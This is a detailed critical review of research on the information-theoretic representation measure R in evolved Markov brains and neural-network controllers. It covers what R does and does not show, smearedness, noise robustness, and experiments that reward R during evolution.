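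For Markov brains, their inference is sound. All gates in the experiment are deterministic, so the sensors and the other nodes at one step together fix the motors at the next, and H(A_t+1|S_t,M_t) is 0. It follows that

H_unpred = I(A_t+1 : M_t|S_t).

This is the formula for R with the agent's next action in place of the environment. It is zero for any purely reactive agent, so a rising value means that the agent's behaviour depends increasingly on its internal states.

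The case is weaker for neural networks. By definition, predictive information and unpredicted entropy add up to the total entropy of the motors. Marstaller and colleagues say that this total stays fairly constant, so the growth in unpredicted entropy must come from internal states taking over. That fits the Markov brains, in which predictive information fell while unpredicted entropy grew. But in the neural networks both grew, so the total must have grown too, and at least some of the increase in unpredicted entropy reflects more varied motor output.

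The motor coding adds another complication because 00 and 11 both make the agent stand still. A hidden node that switches the motors between these two states can add up to one bit of unpredicted entropy without the agent moving. Counting three actions instead of four motor states would remove this problem.

Even with that correction, R shows only that some internal states carry information about the environment, and unpredicted entropy shows only that some internal states influence the motors. They need not be the same states. Suppose one hidden node alternates between 0 and 1 and drives the motors, while four others store the last sensor reading and don't affect the motors. Both measures would be well above zero, although nothing the agent remembers about the block affects what it does. Selection makes such a network unlikely among fit agents, because the task apparently cannot be solved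 without memory. But Marstaller and colleagues conclude from the two trends alone that R measures representations that the networks create as an adaptive strategy, which the trends don't establish by themselves.

A more direct test is to interfere with the memory. Marstaller and colleagues describe a knock-out procedure that forces a node to 0 or to 1 and checks whether fitness changes. They propose it for finding nodes that do nothing, but it could also test whether knocking out the nodes with the highest R lowers fitness the most, which would connect R to behaviour. R is also not the only measure that rises alongside fitness. Their measure of integrated information, which captures processing by the network as a whole beyond that of its separate nodes, rose by about the same amount in both types.

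### Does R rise in other controllers?

Later studies tracked R in five more kinds of controller. The table shows their results alongside those from 2013 and lists the two claims separately.

| Controller | Average R over the generations | R and fitness among final agents |
|---|---|---|
| Markov brain (Marstaller and colleagues) | Rose | Correlation of 0.55 |
| Neural network with evolved wiring (Marstaller and colleagues) | Rose, to a lower level | No correlation (−0.10) |
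| Neural network with fixed wiring (Marstaller and colleagues) | Roughly constant, data not shown | Not reported |
| Markov brain, recurrent network and LSTM (Hintze and colleagues) | Rose in lineages that ended with perfect fitness | Not testable, because all these agents are perfect |
| Three genetic-programming controllers (Kirkpatrick) | Rose | Not reported |

Hintze and colleagues evolved 400 populations each of Markov brains, recurrent neural networks and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM is a recurrent network with an additional store of values and gates that control how much of the store to keep and how much to add. People usually train such networks by gradient descent, adjusting the weights step by step to reduce an error. Here the weights evolved by mutation, like the gates of the Markov brains. Each network had ten recurrent nodes, or ten of each kind in the LSTM.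 The researchers also weakened selection by changing the score by a factor of 1.05 per trial instead of 1.1.

After 10,000 generations, 154 of the Markov-brain runs had reached perfect fitness, compared with 130 of the recurrent networks and 64 of the LSTMs. The researchers chose 30 perfect agents of each type at random and followed R along their lines of descent. On average, R rose in all three types, on a scale that extends to about 1.2 bits. These averages cover only successful lineages. The 246 Markov-brain runs that fell short of perfect fitness may have gained just as much R, and comparing the two groups would have been a good test of whether fitter agents have more.

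The success rates do, however, make the type of gate a less likely cause of the 2013 difference. The recurrent networks, like the neural networks of 2013, could only compute weighted sums and tanh, yet they reached perfect fitness in 33 per cent of runs, compared with 39 per cent for Markov brains. A gap of that size could be due to chance. So tanh arithmetic doesn't prevent a network from storing what this task requires. LSTMs, which engineers designed to hold information over time, succeeded in only 16 per cent of runs, so a design that favours memory doesn't guarantee success. The comparison with 2013 isn't clean, because the agents in this version had 32 steps to watch each block instead of 20, and recurrent networks connect every node to every other from the start.

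Later papers' descriptions of the earlier results should be read with some caution. Hintze and colleagues cite the 2013 study for the observation that R changes only slightly in recurrent networks. That fits only the fixed-wiring trial, since the networks whose curves Marstaller and colleagues plotted gained R. Kirkpatrick writes that the 2013 study found that recurrent networks evolve representations early and already have a high level of them while their performance lags, but the study reports a lower final R for neural networks than for Markov brains. He also cites it for a positive correlation between R and performance, without mentioning that this held only for Markov brains.

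Kirkpatrick's own experiments used genetic programming, in which evolution assembles mathematical operations into a tree that takes inputs at its leaves and delivers a result at its root. An ordinary tree has no memory, so he compared three ways of adding one:

- Markov brains whose gates perform the operations of genetic programming, such as adding or comparing two values.
- A "GP-Forest", with a separate tree for each motor node and each hidden node. Every tree can read the sensors and the hidden values from the step before.
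- A "GP-Vector" controller, a single tree that operates on the complete list of sensor, hidden and motor values at once.

All three had eight hidden nodes. Kirkpatrick ran 400 replicates of 40,000 generations for each, four times as long as in 2013, on two tasks. One was block catching. In the other, the agent sees two numbers between 0 and 5, one after the other, each shown by activating that many sensors. It has three time steps after each number and must then indicate which was larger. This task needs memory because the first number is gone when the second appears. The concepts used to calculate R were the two numbers and which of them was larger, so R can also be used for a task without a body or a moving object.

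R rose in all three controllers. It was highest in the GP-Forest, followed by the Markov brains, and lowest in the GP-Vector controller, which also performed worst on both tasks. On the number task, the controllers ranked in the same order by performance as by R. In block catching, the GP-Forest and the Markov brains performed almost identically although the GP-Forest had a higher R, so some of its additional information about the block evidently didn't help it catch more blocks. Kirkpatrick does not report whether, within each type of controller, the replicates with higher R were also fitter.

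Schossau and colleagues, who used R and similar measures to speed up evolution in Markov brains, expected their results to depend on the type of network, how easily it evolves, and how well each measure can be assessed in it. The evidence on R fits that expectation better than it fits the 2013 claim that the system makes no difference. The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Hintze and Adami worked on the 2013 and 2018 studies and supervised Kirkpatrick's dissertation, and no one outside this group appears to have repeated the experiments in 2025 or 2026.

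## What do the evolved networks keep in memory, where, and from how long ago?

R is a single total for a whole network, so it doesn't show which nodes hold the information, what the information is about, or how old it is. To investigate this, Marstaller and colleagues analyzed one Markov brain that made no mistakes in the 80 trials.

### Inside one perfect network

Marstaller and colleagues' wiring diagram has an arrow from one node to another wherever a gate reads the first and writes to the second. They left out every node that no gate writes to, because such a node stays at 0 and does nothing. The diagram shows twelve working nodes: four sensors (0 to 3), six hidden nodes (4, 5, 6, 7, 10 and 12) and two motors (14 and 15). The other four hidden nodes play no part, so a perfect score requires at most six of the ten hidden nodes.

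The knock-out procedure, which counts a node as inert if forcing it to 0 or 1 leaves fitness unchanged, can give a different answer. A gate may read a node that no gate writes to, and forcing that node to 1 could then change the agent's behaviour. The procedure can also count an active node as inert, for example if a second node holds the same information. The paper gives no knock-out results for this network.

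Because every gate is deterministic, a logic program could turn the gates' tables into rules that use only NOT, AND and OR. There are eight rules, one for each hidden or motor node. The shortest is the rule for node 6:

next value of 6 = (NOT 4) AND (0 OR 6).

Node 6 will be on at the next step if node 4 is off now and either sensor 0 or node 6 itself is on. This is the kind of memory loop described earlier, and node 4 switches it off.

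Hidden node 10 and motor 14 also read their own last values. When sensor 2 and node 10 are both on, motor 14 keeps its value, so it serves as memory as well as moving the agent. Nodes 5, 7 and 10 read motor 14 too, which gives them information about the agent's last move. Marstaller and colleagues call this kinesthesia, the sense of one's own motion. In this network it is incomplete, because no rule reads motor 15. If motor 14 was on, the agent either moved left or stood still, and motor 14's value doesn't distinguish the two.

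The paper doesn't trace a trial, but the rules are short enough to run by hand. I assume that the sensors are numbered from left to right and that node 14 is the first of the two motor nodes. After a few steps with no block overhead, the network settles into a state in which only nodes 4 and 12 are on and the agent stands still. The table shows what the rules produce when a block then arrives from the left. The values of nodes 7 and 12 are from the moment of each reading, and the move is the network's response.

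| Step | Small block: reading | Nodes 7, 12 | Move | Large block: reading | Nodes 7, 12 | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 | 0, 1 | none | 1000 | 0, 1 | none |
| 2 | 1100 | 0, 1 | none | 1100 | 0, 1 | none |
| 3 | 0100 | 0, 0 | none | 1100 | 0, 0 | none |
| 4 | 0000 | 0, 0 | none | 1100 | 0, 0 | none |
| 5 | 0010 | 0, 1 | none | 0110 | 0, 0 | left |
| 6 | 0011 | 0, 1 | right | 0011 | 1, 0 | left |
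| 7 | 0011 | 0, 1 | right | 0001 | 1, 0 | none |

At step 6 the sensors read the same for both blocks, but the agent moves right with the small block and left, away from the large one. The difference comes from memory. As long as node 7 and sensor 3 are off, node 12 holds the opposite of what sensor 1 read one step earlier. When the large block reaches sensor 2, it has just been over sensor 1, so node 12 is off. This turns on motor 14 and node 7, and node 7 then stops sensor 3 from moving the agent right. The small block spends a step hidden in the gap before it reaches sensor 2, so node 12 is on again and the agent waits. Once sensor 3 fires, the agent moves right at the same speed as the small block and stays under it.

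A single trial is thus easy to follow, but Marstaller and colleagues call the design "epistemically opaque", the philosopher Paul Humphreys's term for designs that people don't understand on a fundamental level. They call it that because a list of rules may not be the simplest description of a network. Finding the minimal logic behind a network's behaviour is believed to be computationally intractable, so in general nobody can be sure that a shorter description doesn't exist.

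The rule for motor 15 joins four alternatives with OR. Three of them amount to a single XOR, which is on when exactly one of these conditions is true: node 6 is on, or sensor 0 is on and node 4 is off. The program's output contains only NOT, AND and OR, so readers have to spot this simpler form themselves.

Still, computational intractability seems a minor obstacle in a network where no rule has more than seven inputs. A bigger problem is that the rules determine each node's next value but don't show what that value represents. Node 12 records sensor 1 in some situations and depends on sensor 3 and node 7 in others. A full explanation would have to cover all 80 trials. R can be calculated without such an explanation, which Marstaller and colleagues consider its main strength.

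### Which nodes hold which concepts

They therefore calculated R separately for each of the six hidden nodes and each concept, for the agents along the line of descent that led to this network. Some nodes mostly carried information about one concept, while others carried information about several. The amounts changed over the generations, so a node's role was not fixed. The charts' scale ends at 0.4 bits, so no single node carried nearly enough information to answer a yes-or-no question about the block. The charts follow only one lineage and leave out the motor nodes, although the 2013 definition of M includes them.

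Values for single nodes can miss information that a group of nodes holds jointly. Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, found evolved Markov brains in which two nodes together determined a bit that neither revealed alone. Charts like those from 2013 would give both nodes a value of zero.

Marstaller and colleagues write that finding the group of nodes that best represents a concept would require searching all the ways of dividing up the network. They didn't carry out this search, though six hidden nodes form only 63 possible groups and ten form 1,023. Their conclusion that several nodes usually represent a concept synergistically is plausible, given how often the rules combine nodes, but they report no value for any pair of nodes.

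### How far back the memory reaches

So far, R has compared memory with the environment at the same moment. Marstaller and colleagues also compared it with the environment k steps earlier, while still taking the current sensor readings into account:

R(t−k) = I(E at t−k : M at t | S at t).

In both Markov brains and neural networks, R was larger for the environment one step back than for the present, and larger still for two steps back. It was smaller at three steps back, although the paper doesn't show those data. All the plotted curves rose over the generations, much as ordinary R did.

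Marstaller and colleagues conclude that both types of network evolved a memory that reaches back more than one step. They suggest that the peak at two steps comes from how the networks process information. Signals need at least two time steps to produce a decision, because it takes at least two readings to tell which way a block is moving. The agent then has to decide soon afterwards to reach the right place in time.

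This fits how gates work, because each gate adds a delay of one step, so a node two gates away from the sensors describes the world as it was two steps ago. The choice of concepts also affects the result. A block's size and direction never change during a trial, so the information memory adds about either one is practically the same at every k. The peak must therefore come from the other two concepts, the side the block is on and whether any sensor is active (E0), or from their combinations with size and direction.

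E0 is a problem here because it adds nothing to ordinary R but can contribute when E comes from the past. The current sensor reading doesn't determine whether a sensor was active one step ago. For the agent that stands still and stores its previous reading, R is 0.56 bits for the present and 0.90 bits for one step back. Without E0, the second value is 0.59 bits, so E0 accounts for nearly all of the increase.

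Evolved agents move and can store more than one reading, so E0 may explain less of the increase for them. E0 also doesn't obviously explain why the peak is at two steps rather than one. Recalculating the curves with only the other three concepts would show how much of the peak remains.

Even without this problem, the peak would show only which past moment the memory describes best, not how old the information in memory is. If an agent finds out the block's size at step 5 and still holds it at step 20, that information counts equally for every k.

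### Does R build up during an agent's lifetime?

An agent's "lifetime" in this literature is the time it spends on the task, and a new block every 20 steps gives it something new to find out. Marstaller and colleagues write that representations build up during this lifetime, as the agent integrates information about the different concepts to reach a decision. In their view, agents evolve the capacity to represent, but form the representations themselves by observing and interacting with their environment. They take the time-shifted results as support for this, but they don't plot R against the time step within a trial.

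If a network starts every trial in the same state, its memory initially holds no information about the block, so R is 0. Any such network whose average R is positive must therefore have gained information during the trial. It's less obvious whether R keeps rising until the agent commits to catching or avoiding the block, or what happens to R afterwards.

Bohm and colleagues provide some evidence from a harder version of the task. Their agents had eight memory nodes and met blocks of three sizes, and whether to catch or avoid a middle-sized block depended on its direction of movement. They compared the information in memory over whole trials with that in the last quarter of each trial. Their measure is the share of a concept's entropy that a set of memory nodes explains. It doesn't account for the sensors, so it is closer to I(E:M) than to R.

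In the three perfect Markov brains presented, and in others analysed, memory predicted some concepts better towards the end of a trial. In one of the three, a single node came to predict the block's direction. This agrees with the 2013 claim. But even in the last quarter, when the agents had mostly settled on the right behaviour, memory did not fully determine many of the concepts. In the simplest of the three networks, the sensors no longer influenced behaviour at this stage, and memory reliably held only the direction to move. If the network had ever held the block's size, it had lost it by then.

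Bohm and colleagues suggest two explanations for a fall in R during a trial. The agent may discard information about the block once it has made its decision. Or it may use its position as a form of memory, by moving to a place where its sensor readings reflect what it has found out. R would then fall even though the agent can still access the information, because R excludes whatever the sensors currently show. Either way, R need not be highest at the end of a trial, and an average over the whole trial could hide both a rise and a fall.

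### Two kinds of smearedness

Instead of looking at single networks, Hintze and colleagues compared how information is distributed in many networks of different types. They put the values for single nodes and concepts in a matrix with entries

r(i,j) = I(M_i : E_j | S),

where i is a hidden node and j is one of the three concepts of size, side and direction. They expected that an engineer would give each concept a node of its own, and most of this matrix would then be empty. Smearedness measures how far a network departs from that pattern, and it has two forms.

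Smearedness of nodes, S_N, measures how much single nodes mix several concepts. For each node, it takes every pair of concepts and adds the smaller of the two values:

S_N = Σ_i Σ_{j<k} min[r(i,j), r(i,k)].

Smearedness of concepts, S_C, measures how much single concepts are spread over several nodes. For each concept, it takes every pair of nodes and again adds the smaller value:

S_C = Σ_j Σ_{i<k} min[r(i,j), r(k,j)].

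(The running text of the 2018 paper attaches the two names the other way round from its equations. The names here follow the equations.)

Suppose a network has two nodes with these values, in bits:

| | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Node 2 | 0.4 | 0 |

Node 1 holds information about both size and direction, and the smaller of the two amounts is 0.3. Node 2 holds information only about size, so it adds nothing to S_N, which is 0.3. Both nodes hold information about size, and the smaller of the two amounts is 0.4. Only Node 1 holds information about direction, so direction adds nothing to S_C, which is 0.4.

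Both forms are in bits, but they are sums over pairs, not amounts of information. With ten nodes and three concepts, S_C adds up 135 pairs and S_N only 30. If each of ten nodes holds 0.1 bits about size, S_C is 4.5, even though size has only one bit of entropy. Both forms also double if every value in the matrix doubles, so a network can appear more smeared just because its nodes hold more information. Neither form detects information that exists only in combinations of nodes. If two nodes together store the block's size but neither reveals anything about it alone, their smearedness is zero, even though the size is spread across both.

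### Three types of network compared

Hintze and colleagues calculated smearedness for the 348 agents that reached perfect fitness in their experiment. These agents all perform equally well, so differences between them reflect how they store information.

They also tested how well the agents coped with unreliable sensors. At every step, each sensor had a probability p of receiving a random 0 or 1 instead of the true reading. They tested each network 20 times at each value of p, up to 0.2. On average, half of the random values match the true reading, so at p = 0.2 each sensor was wrong in one step out of ten, and at least one of the four was wrong in about a third of steps.

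| | Markov brain | LSTM | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where information about direction sat | In a few nodes, from early in evolution | Mostly in a few nodes, with some in others, and the amounts kept changing | In more or less all nodes |
| Smearedness, both forms | Lowest | In between | Highest |
| Performance with noisy sensors | Best | In between | Worst |

The first row comes from ten randomly chosen lineages of each type. The paper gives the average smearedness only as bar charts, which extend to 0.8 for S_N and to 10 for S_C. The larger number of pairs in S_C would help explain this difference.

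Hintze and colleagues attribute the differences to wiring. In a Markov brain, evolution determines which nodes a gate connects, and a mutation in one gate affects only the nodes connected to it. In recurrent networks and LSTMs, almost everything connects to everything else from the start, so a change in one weight can alter what many nodes hold. That would also explain why the LSTMs kept shifting information between nodes over the generations. This explanation is reasonable, but the three network types also differ in other ways. For example, Markov brains are binary while the other two use continuous values, and any conversion of those values to bits could affect the matrix.

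The claim that smearedness makes networks vulnerable to noise has less support. Hintze and colleagues report that robustness and smearedness are negatively correlated across the three types, but they fit their line to only three points, the average for each type. Another difference between the types could produce the same order. A better test would be whether less smeared networks cope better with noise within each type. The paper's scatter plot, which includes the imperfect agents, contains the data for this test, but the paper reports no such correlation. As Hintze and colleagues point out, the experiment also doesn't show how networks trained by gradient descent would behave.

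Kirkpatrick later measured smearedness in his three genetic-programming controllers, using S_N because he had found that the two forms broadly correlate. The GP-Forest smeared its information more than the Markov brains in both tasks but performed at least about as well. Its higher R may account for some of the extra smearing. These results show that a network can smear its information and still perform well, though they don't rule out that smearing makes it more sensitive to noise. In Kirkpatrick's later experiments, rewarding agents for either higher or lower smearedness did not improve their performance.

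## Do agents do better when evolution also rewards R?

R rose in most types of controller that researchers evolved, although the researchers did not select for it. The increase has at least three possible explanations. More information in memory may improve an agent's decisions. Better behaviour may raise R as a side effect, because it changes what the sensors leave uncertain. A third factor, such as a growing number of gates, may raise both R and performance.

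An experimenter can test the first explanation by giving extra offspring to agents with more R. If R only accompanies success, the reward should produce agents that have more R but do no better at the task, and they might do worse because some of the selection would favor a useless trait. A gain in performance is harder to interpret, because the reward could help through something that comes with R, such as a larger network.

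### How the reward works

Schossau and colleagues multiplied an agent's usual score by a factor that grows with its R:

w = 1.1^a × (R/R_max + 1).

Here a is the agent's performance, which in block catching is the number of trials it gets right, and R_max is the theoretical maximum of R. An agent whose R is zero keeps its usual score, and an agent whose R equals R_max gets double that score.

Kirkpatrick, who calls this method R-augmentation, used the number of correct trials minus the number of errors as the exponent, and set R_max to 3.0 bits. With these settings, raising R from 0 to 0.63 bits multiplies the score by 1.21, as much as turning one error into a success. Evolved Markov brains had an R of about 0.6 bits in the 2013 study, so their entire R would raise the score by about that much.

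According to Schossau and colleagues, a reward this small can still matter because evolution often gets stuck. Only about a tenth of populations find a perfect solution to the block-catching task, and most of the others stop improving at around 80 per cent of the maximum. To get further, a lineage may need several mutations that help only in combination. For example, a gate that writes a sensor reading into a hidden node is useless until another gate reads that node. Until then, the mutation neither helps nor harms performance, and it can disappear by chance. But it raises R immediately, so if R also increases the number of offspring, the mutation is more likely to survive until a later one makes use of it.

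If evolution doesn't reward R, a mutation that raises R from 0.5 to 0.6 bits and changes nothing else is neutral. In a standard model of a population of 100, it has a 1 in 100 chance of eventually spreading to every member. In Kirkpatrick's version, the same mutation increases the score by about 3 per cent, which raises its chance of spreading to about 1 in 18.

The argument depends on R counting information whether or not the agent uses it, which is a weakness in other contexts. *Evolution of Decision-Making Systems* (Schossau, 2017), a doctoral dissertation with a revised version of the same study, makes this a requirement. A measure that predicted performance would only be a proxy for fitness, and rewarding it would add nothing. R qualifies because an agent can have information about a threat and fail to respond to it. Kirkpatrick describes the process as exaptation, which in biology means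 that a trait evolves for one reason and later becomes useful for another.

### One experiment with two outcomes

Schossau and colleagues tested eight measures as possible rewards, one at a time. These included R, as well as measures of the network's wiring and of how information flows through it. For each measure, they evolved 128 populations of Markov brains for 10,000 generations and compared the results with populations selected on performance alone. The settings were almost the same as in the 2013 study.

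Versions of the study report different results for R. The 2015 preprint reports that five of the eight measures, including R, improved evolution in block catching. In Schossau's dissertation, only three did, and R was not among them. The dissertation chapter uses the same number of runs and generations as the preprint but does not explain why the results differ. The table shows the chapter's results for average performance.

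| Measure rewarded | What raises it | Effect on block catching (Schossau) |
|---|---|---|
| Density | Having many of the possible connections between nodes | Better (P < 0.0001) |
| Graph diameter | Long paths between the most distant nodes | Better (P < 0.05) |
| Integrated information, approximated | Processing by the whole network beyond that of single nodes | Better (P < 0.05) |
| R | Information about the environment that the sensors do not supply | No significant effect |
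| Genome length | Room for more gates | No significant effect |
| Predictive information, sensors to motors | Motor output that follows from sensor readings | No significant effect |
| Sparseness | Having few connections | Worse (P < 0.05) |
| Predictive information, sensors to sensors | Sensor readings that predict the next ones | Worse (P < 0.01) |

If the eight comparisons are independent, there is about a one in three chance that at least one will reach P < 0.05 by luck. Among the measures in the table that helped, only density clearly passes a stricter threshold. The number of perfect agents appears only in a bar chart, without exact values, but Schossau writes that rewarding density was the most reliable way to produce them.

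The preprint's results also contradict its conclusions about whether sparse or dense networks are better. In the dissertation, density improves performance and sparseness reduces it. Schossau suggests that this is because Markov brains start out small and have to grow to fit the problem. He also found that rewarding density increased nearly all the other measures, and vice versa. If this applies to R, agents rewarded for R will also tend to have denser networks, and the extra connections could improve their performance regardless of what they represent.

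The study's other task was to generate random numbers without any source of randomness. The network receives a single bit that alternates between 0 and 1, and produces output for 500 steps. Networks score higher the less a compression program can shorten their output, because regular sequences compress well. The three measures that helped in block catching also helped here. Schossau did not use R, because this environment has no state that an agent could represent. R would also be 0 by definition, because the alternating bit is the only thing outside the network that changes and the sensor always shows it, so H(E|S) is 0.

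### Selecting for R alone

Rewarding R could also help if the movements an agent has to make to learn more about the blocks happen to catch the right ones. Selection on R alone would then be enough to produce good performance. Schossau tested this by repeating the experiments with each measure as the only selection criterion.

Each measure increased when evolution selected for it alone. Selecting for R also raised integrated information somewhat, and vice versa. Schossau conjectures that a network needs to integrate information to form representations, even if it never uses them. In the text, he discusses performance only on the random-number task, where none of the measures made a substantial difference. The effect of selecting for R alone on block catching appears only in a chart.

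There is good reason to expect little benefit from rewarding R, because an agent can have a high R and still perform badly. R cannot exceed the uncertainty that the sensors leave about the environment, so an agent can keep this limit high by staying away from the block. For example, an agent could watch a block until it knows the size and direction, store both, and then move out of the way. Its R would be high because its memory holds two facts about the block while its sensors show nothing. But it would avoid every block, including the small ones it should catch, and get only half of the trials right.

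### The larger experiments

Kirkpatrick tested this again with more runs, evolving Markov brains with deterministic gates for 40,000 generations, 800 times with the reward for R and 800 times without. The world was 16 units wide and 34 high, so there were 64 trials. Populations rewarded for R improved faster and reached a higher average performance (P = 1.88 × 10⁻⁶⁷). Part of this work had appeared in a 2019 conference paper by Kirkpatrick and Hintze.

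It is unclear how large a gain this P value implies. If the test compared the 800 final agents from each group, it implies that a randomly chosen rewarded agent outperformed a randomly chosen unrewarded one about three times in four, counting ties as half. An effect that large would almost certainly have shown up in Schossau's 128 runs, so the number of runs alone cannot explain why he found none. The two studies also differed in arena size, number of generations, mutation rates and the list of concepts in E, any of which might be responsible. If the test instead compared points along the two average curves, the P value gives little information about how much individual agents gained.

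The advantage also appeared with other types of gate. Kirkpatrick ran 500 replicates of 10,000 generations, with and without the reward, for each of four other types: probabilistic logic gates, genetic-programming gates, neural-network gates, and NEAT gates, which apply a further mathematical function to the result of a neural-network gate. In the last three, the rewarded populations were ahead on average for at least 80 per cent of the generations. Kirkpatrick does not claim this for probabilistic gates. The scale of the chart for probabilistic gates runs only from 30 to 38. If it counts correct trials out of 64, even the best of these populations did only slightly better than an agent that avoids every block, which would score 32.

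He also tested eight versions of the task, combining four pairs of small and large block widths (2 and 4, 1 and 5, 3 and 5, or 2 and 6 units) with a sensor gap of two or three units. Agents evolved with the reward for R did significantly better in all eight.

Kirkpatrick tested three controllers based on genetic programming on both block catching and the number-comparison task, and reported that they also gained from the reward. He and Hintze adapted the number task in 2019 from studies of animals and people. It is useful here because the agent doesn't move, so it can't improve its sensor readings by positioning itself. Every sensor receives random noise in the steps after each number, and the same number can appear in different patterns (any two of the five sensors can show a 2), so remembering particular sensors is not enough.

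### Blocks the agents had never seen

A network that evolves quickly to fit its task may fail when conditions change. Kirkpatrick tested the agents from the eight versions of the task with blocks of different sizes, keeping the gap between their sensors the same. For instance, agents that had evolved with blocks of 2 and 4 units faced blocks of 1 and 5.

Rewarded agents did slightly but significantly better in three of the eight cases, and the other five showed no significant difference. Kirkpatrick concludes that the reward doesn't harm generalization. But the rewarded agents had done better with the original blocks in all eight versions, so at least part of their advantage did not carry over to the new blocks. If the reward had produced more general knowledge about falling blocks, the agents should have kept more of that advantage.

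### Noise in testing and noise in evolution

Kirkpatrick first took agents that had evolved without sensor noise and added it only when he tested them. He used the same kind of noise as Hintze and colleagues, with probabilities from 0 to 0.2 in steps of 0.01. He found no consistent difference between agents evolved with and without the reward for R.

This result is puzzling because one of the noise levels was zero, and without noise the rewarded agents had clearly done better in the same comparison. Perhaps the statistical test compared the averages for the different noise levels. Performance falls as noise increases, and that variation could hide a smaller gap between the two groups. If the gap did close, the rewarded agents must have lost more performance to noise than the others. Either way, the experiment provides no evidence that rewarding R makes agents more robust to noise.

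In the other experiment, Kirkpatrick added noise during evolution, with 350 replicates at each noise level. The rewarded populations did better (P = 5.95 × 10⁻⁵). He writes that this advantage held in environments without noise, so it shows that the reward helped evolution find good agents under difficult conditions, not that the agents themselves coped better with noise.

He offers two explanations. The first is that noise makes an agent's score a less reliable guide to its ability, and R gives selection a second measure to act on. The second is that rewarding R favours agents that explore more, because they need more observations to refine what they know, and these observations also help them compensate for errors. He did not test these explanations against each other.

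Sensor noise can also inflate the measured R, because it spreads an agent's record over more of the possible states. Some of the reward may therefore have gone to agents whose memory merely varied a lot. The populations improved anyway, which suggests that the reward can help even if it doesn't measure knowledge accurately.

### Learning from fewer trials

Rewarding R might also help when agents are scored on only some of the trials. Kirkpatrick calculated both performance and R from random subsets of between 1 and 64 trials, with 200 runs for each of twelve subset sizes. He tested Markov brains, recurrent neural networks, and Markov brains with neural-network gates. He concluded that populations rewarded for R can evolve on far fewer trials and still perform about as well as those that see all 64. Using fewer trials can also save some of the time needed to calculate R for every agent in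 every generation.

To see whether these agents had learned more than the trials they were shown, he withheld 16 of the 64 trials and tested the final agents on them. The withheld trials were random, all those from four starting positions, or all those with one combination of size and direction. He also tested the agents on new block sizes. The rewarded agents did better than the others in some of these tests and equally well in the rest.

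In the smallest subsets, R can count for more than success. With a single trial and the formula described above, success is worth a factor of 1.21 compared with failure. The block's size and direction cannot vary within one trial, so R can only come from the side the block is on. That is at most 1 bit, worth a factor of up to 1.33, and it contains nothing about the block's size, which determines whether to catch it. With all 64 trials, performance counts for far more than R. Gains at very small subsets and gains with the full set may therefore have different causes, and the small subsets provide weaker evidence about whether knowing the relevant facts helps.

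### Does more R always help?

The formula rewards every increase in R, however high R already is. To examine whether the best agents have the highest R, Kirkpatrick used MAP-Elites, a search method that keeps a varied collection of solutions instead of a single population. He divided the possible agents into a grid, with ranges of R along one axis and ranges of smearedness, the extent to which information is mixed or spread among nodes, along the other. The algorithm repeatedly produces new agents from those in the grid, and each cell keeps only the best agent found so far within its ranges. An agent with low R therefore never competes with one that has high R.

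| Task | R of the best cell | Smearedness of the best cell |
|---|---|---|
| Block catching | 0.8 to 1.0 bits | 3.6 to 4.5 |
| Number comparison | 1.0 to 1.2 bits | 2.7 to 3.6 |

The values are averages over runs. In block catching, the best value is about a third of the 3.0-bit maximum. The smearedness values are harder to interpret because he uses S_N, the smearedness of nodes, but his numbers are closer to those Hintze and colleagues reported for S_C.

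There are three possible reasons why performance peaks at a moderate R. Once an agent knows whether to catch a block and where it is going, more information about it may be useless. In the number task, only one bit matters after the second number has appeared. Good performance also limits R, because an agent that catches a small block usually has it in view at the end, and R excludes what the sensors show. Finally, agents in some high-R cells may perform badly only because the search rarely reached those cells.

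R-augmentation can still be reasonable even though performance peaks at moderate R. Increasing R from 1.0 to 1.2 bits raises the score by only 5 per cent, much less than one additional correct trial does, so agents gain little by increasing R at the expense of performance.

### Did representations help, or only the search?

Kirkpatrick looked for the cause of the gain by studying his "Buffet Brains", Markov brains that can use all five types of gate at once. In 500 runs, populations rewarded for R again did better. He compared the number and proportion of each type of gate in the networks, and how many connections formed the short loops that can hold a value over time. Loops of one or two nodes made up around 8 per cent of connections with or without the reward. He concluded that differences in structure do not explain the gain, which makes it less likely that rewarding R works only by producing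 larger or denser networks.

The mutations along the lines of descent did differ. Each step from parent to offspring can change both fitness and R. Kirkpatrick grouped the steps by the ratio of these two changes and compared the size and frequency of the steps in each group. Both distributions differed significantly between rewarded and unrewarded lineages. He takes this as evidence that the reward changes the course of evolution rather than the kind of network it produces.

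This agrees with the argument about neutral mutations, but some difference was bound to appear because rewarding R affects which mutations survive. A stricter test would find mutations that raised R without changing performance, then remove them from later descendants that perform better. If the later gains disappeared, they depended on information that was useless at first.

The experiments therefore give stronger evidence that rewarding R helps evolution search for solutions than that it does so by improving representations. Populations evolved without the reward also sometimes find perfect solutions, so the reward isn't necessary for finding them. In Schossau's comparison, rewarding density, which has no direct connection to the environment, worked better than rewarding R. Rewarding sparseness or one form of predictive information made results worse, and rewarding longer genomes made no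 significant difference. The choice of reward clearly matters, but none of these studies shows that rewarding R helps because R measures what agents know about the block.

One way to test whether the content of an agent's memory matters would be to reward the conditional entropy H(M|S) instead of R. It measures how much the memory varies once the sensor readings are known, whether or not that variation relates to the block. If rewarding it worked as well as rewarding R, variation alone would be enough. Another option is to reward R for one concept at a time, because knowing a block's size should help more than knowing its side if the content matters. A third is to reward knowledge of something irrelevant, such as colour in Kirkpatrick's example of two-coloured blocks. He expects this would probably not speed up evolution.

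## Can R be high when the agent has no usable representation?

### Information that the agent ignores

R counts information in memory whether or not the agent acts on it. Schossau and colleagues concede this, and add that another agent may do well using its sensors alone, without any representations. Marstaller and colleagues say that what a system represents depends on its goals, so they seem to want a representation to be more than stored information. But the formula for R includes neither the agent's goals nor its actions.

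R does at least limit how much remembered information can affect the agent's next move. Because the gates in the 2013 experiment were deterministic, the next move can depend on the block, for a given sensor reading, only through the memory. It follows that

I(E_t : A_t+1 | S_t) ≤ I(E_t : M_t | S_t) = R,

where A_t+1 is the state of the motors one step later. The left side is the part of R that shows up in the next move. Calculating it takes no new experiment, because the recordings already contain all the variables. For the agent described earlier whose motors ignore its stored sensor readings, the left side is exactly 0, although R is well above zero. A low value doesn't rule out use altogether, since a memory might affect a move only several steps later.

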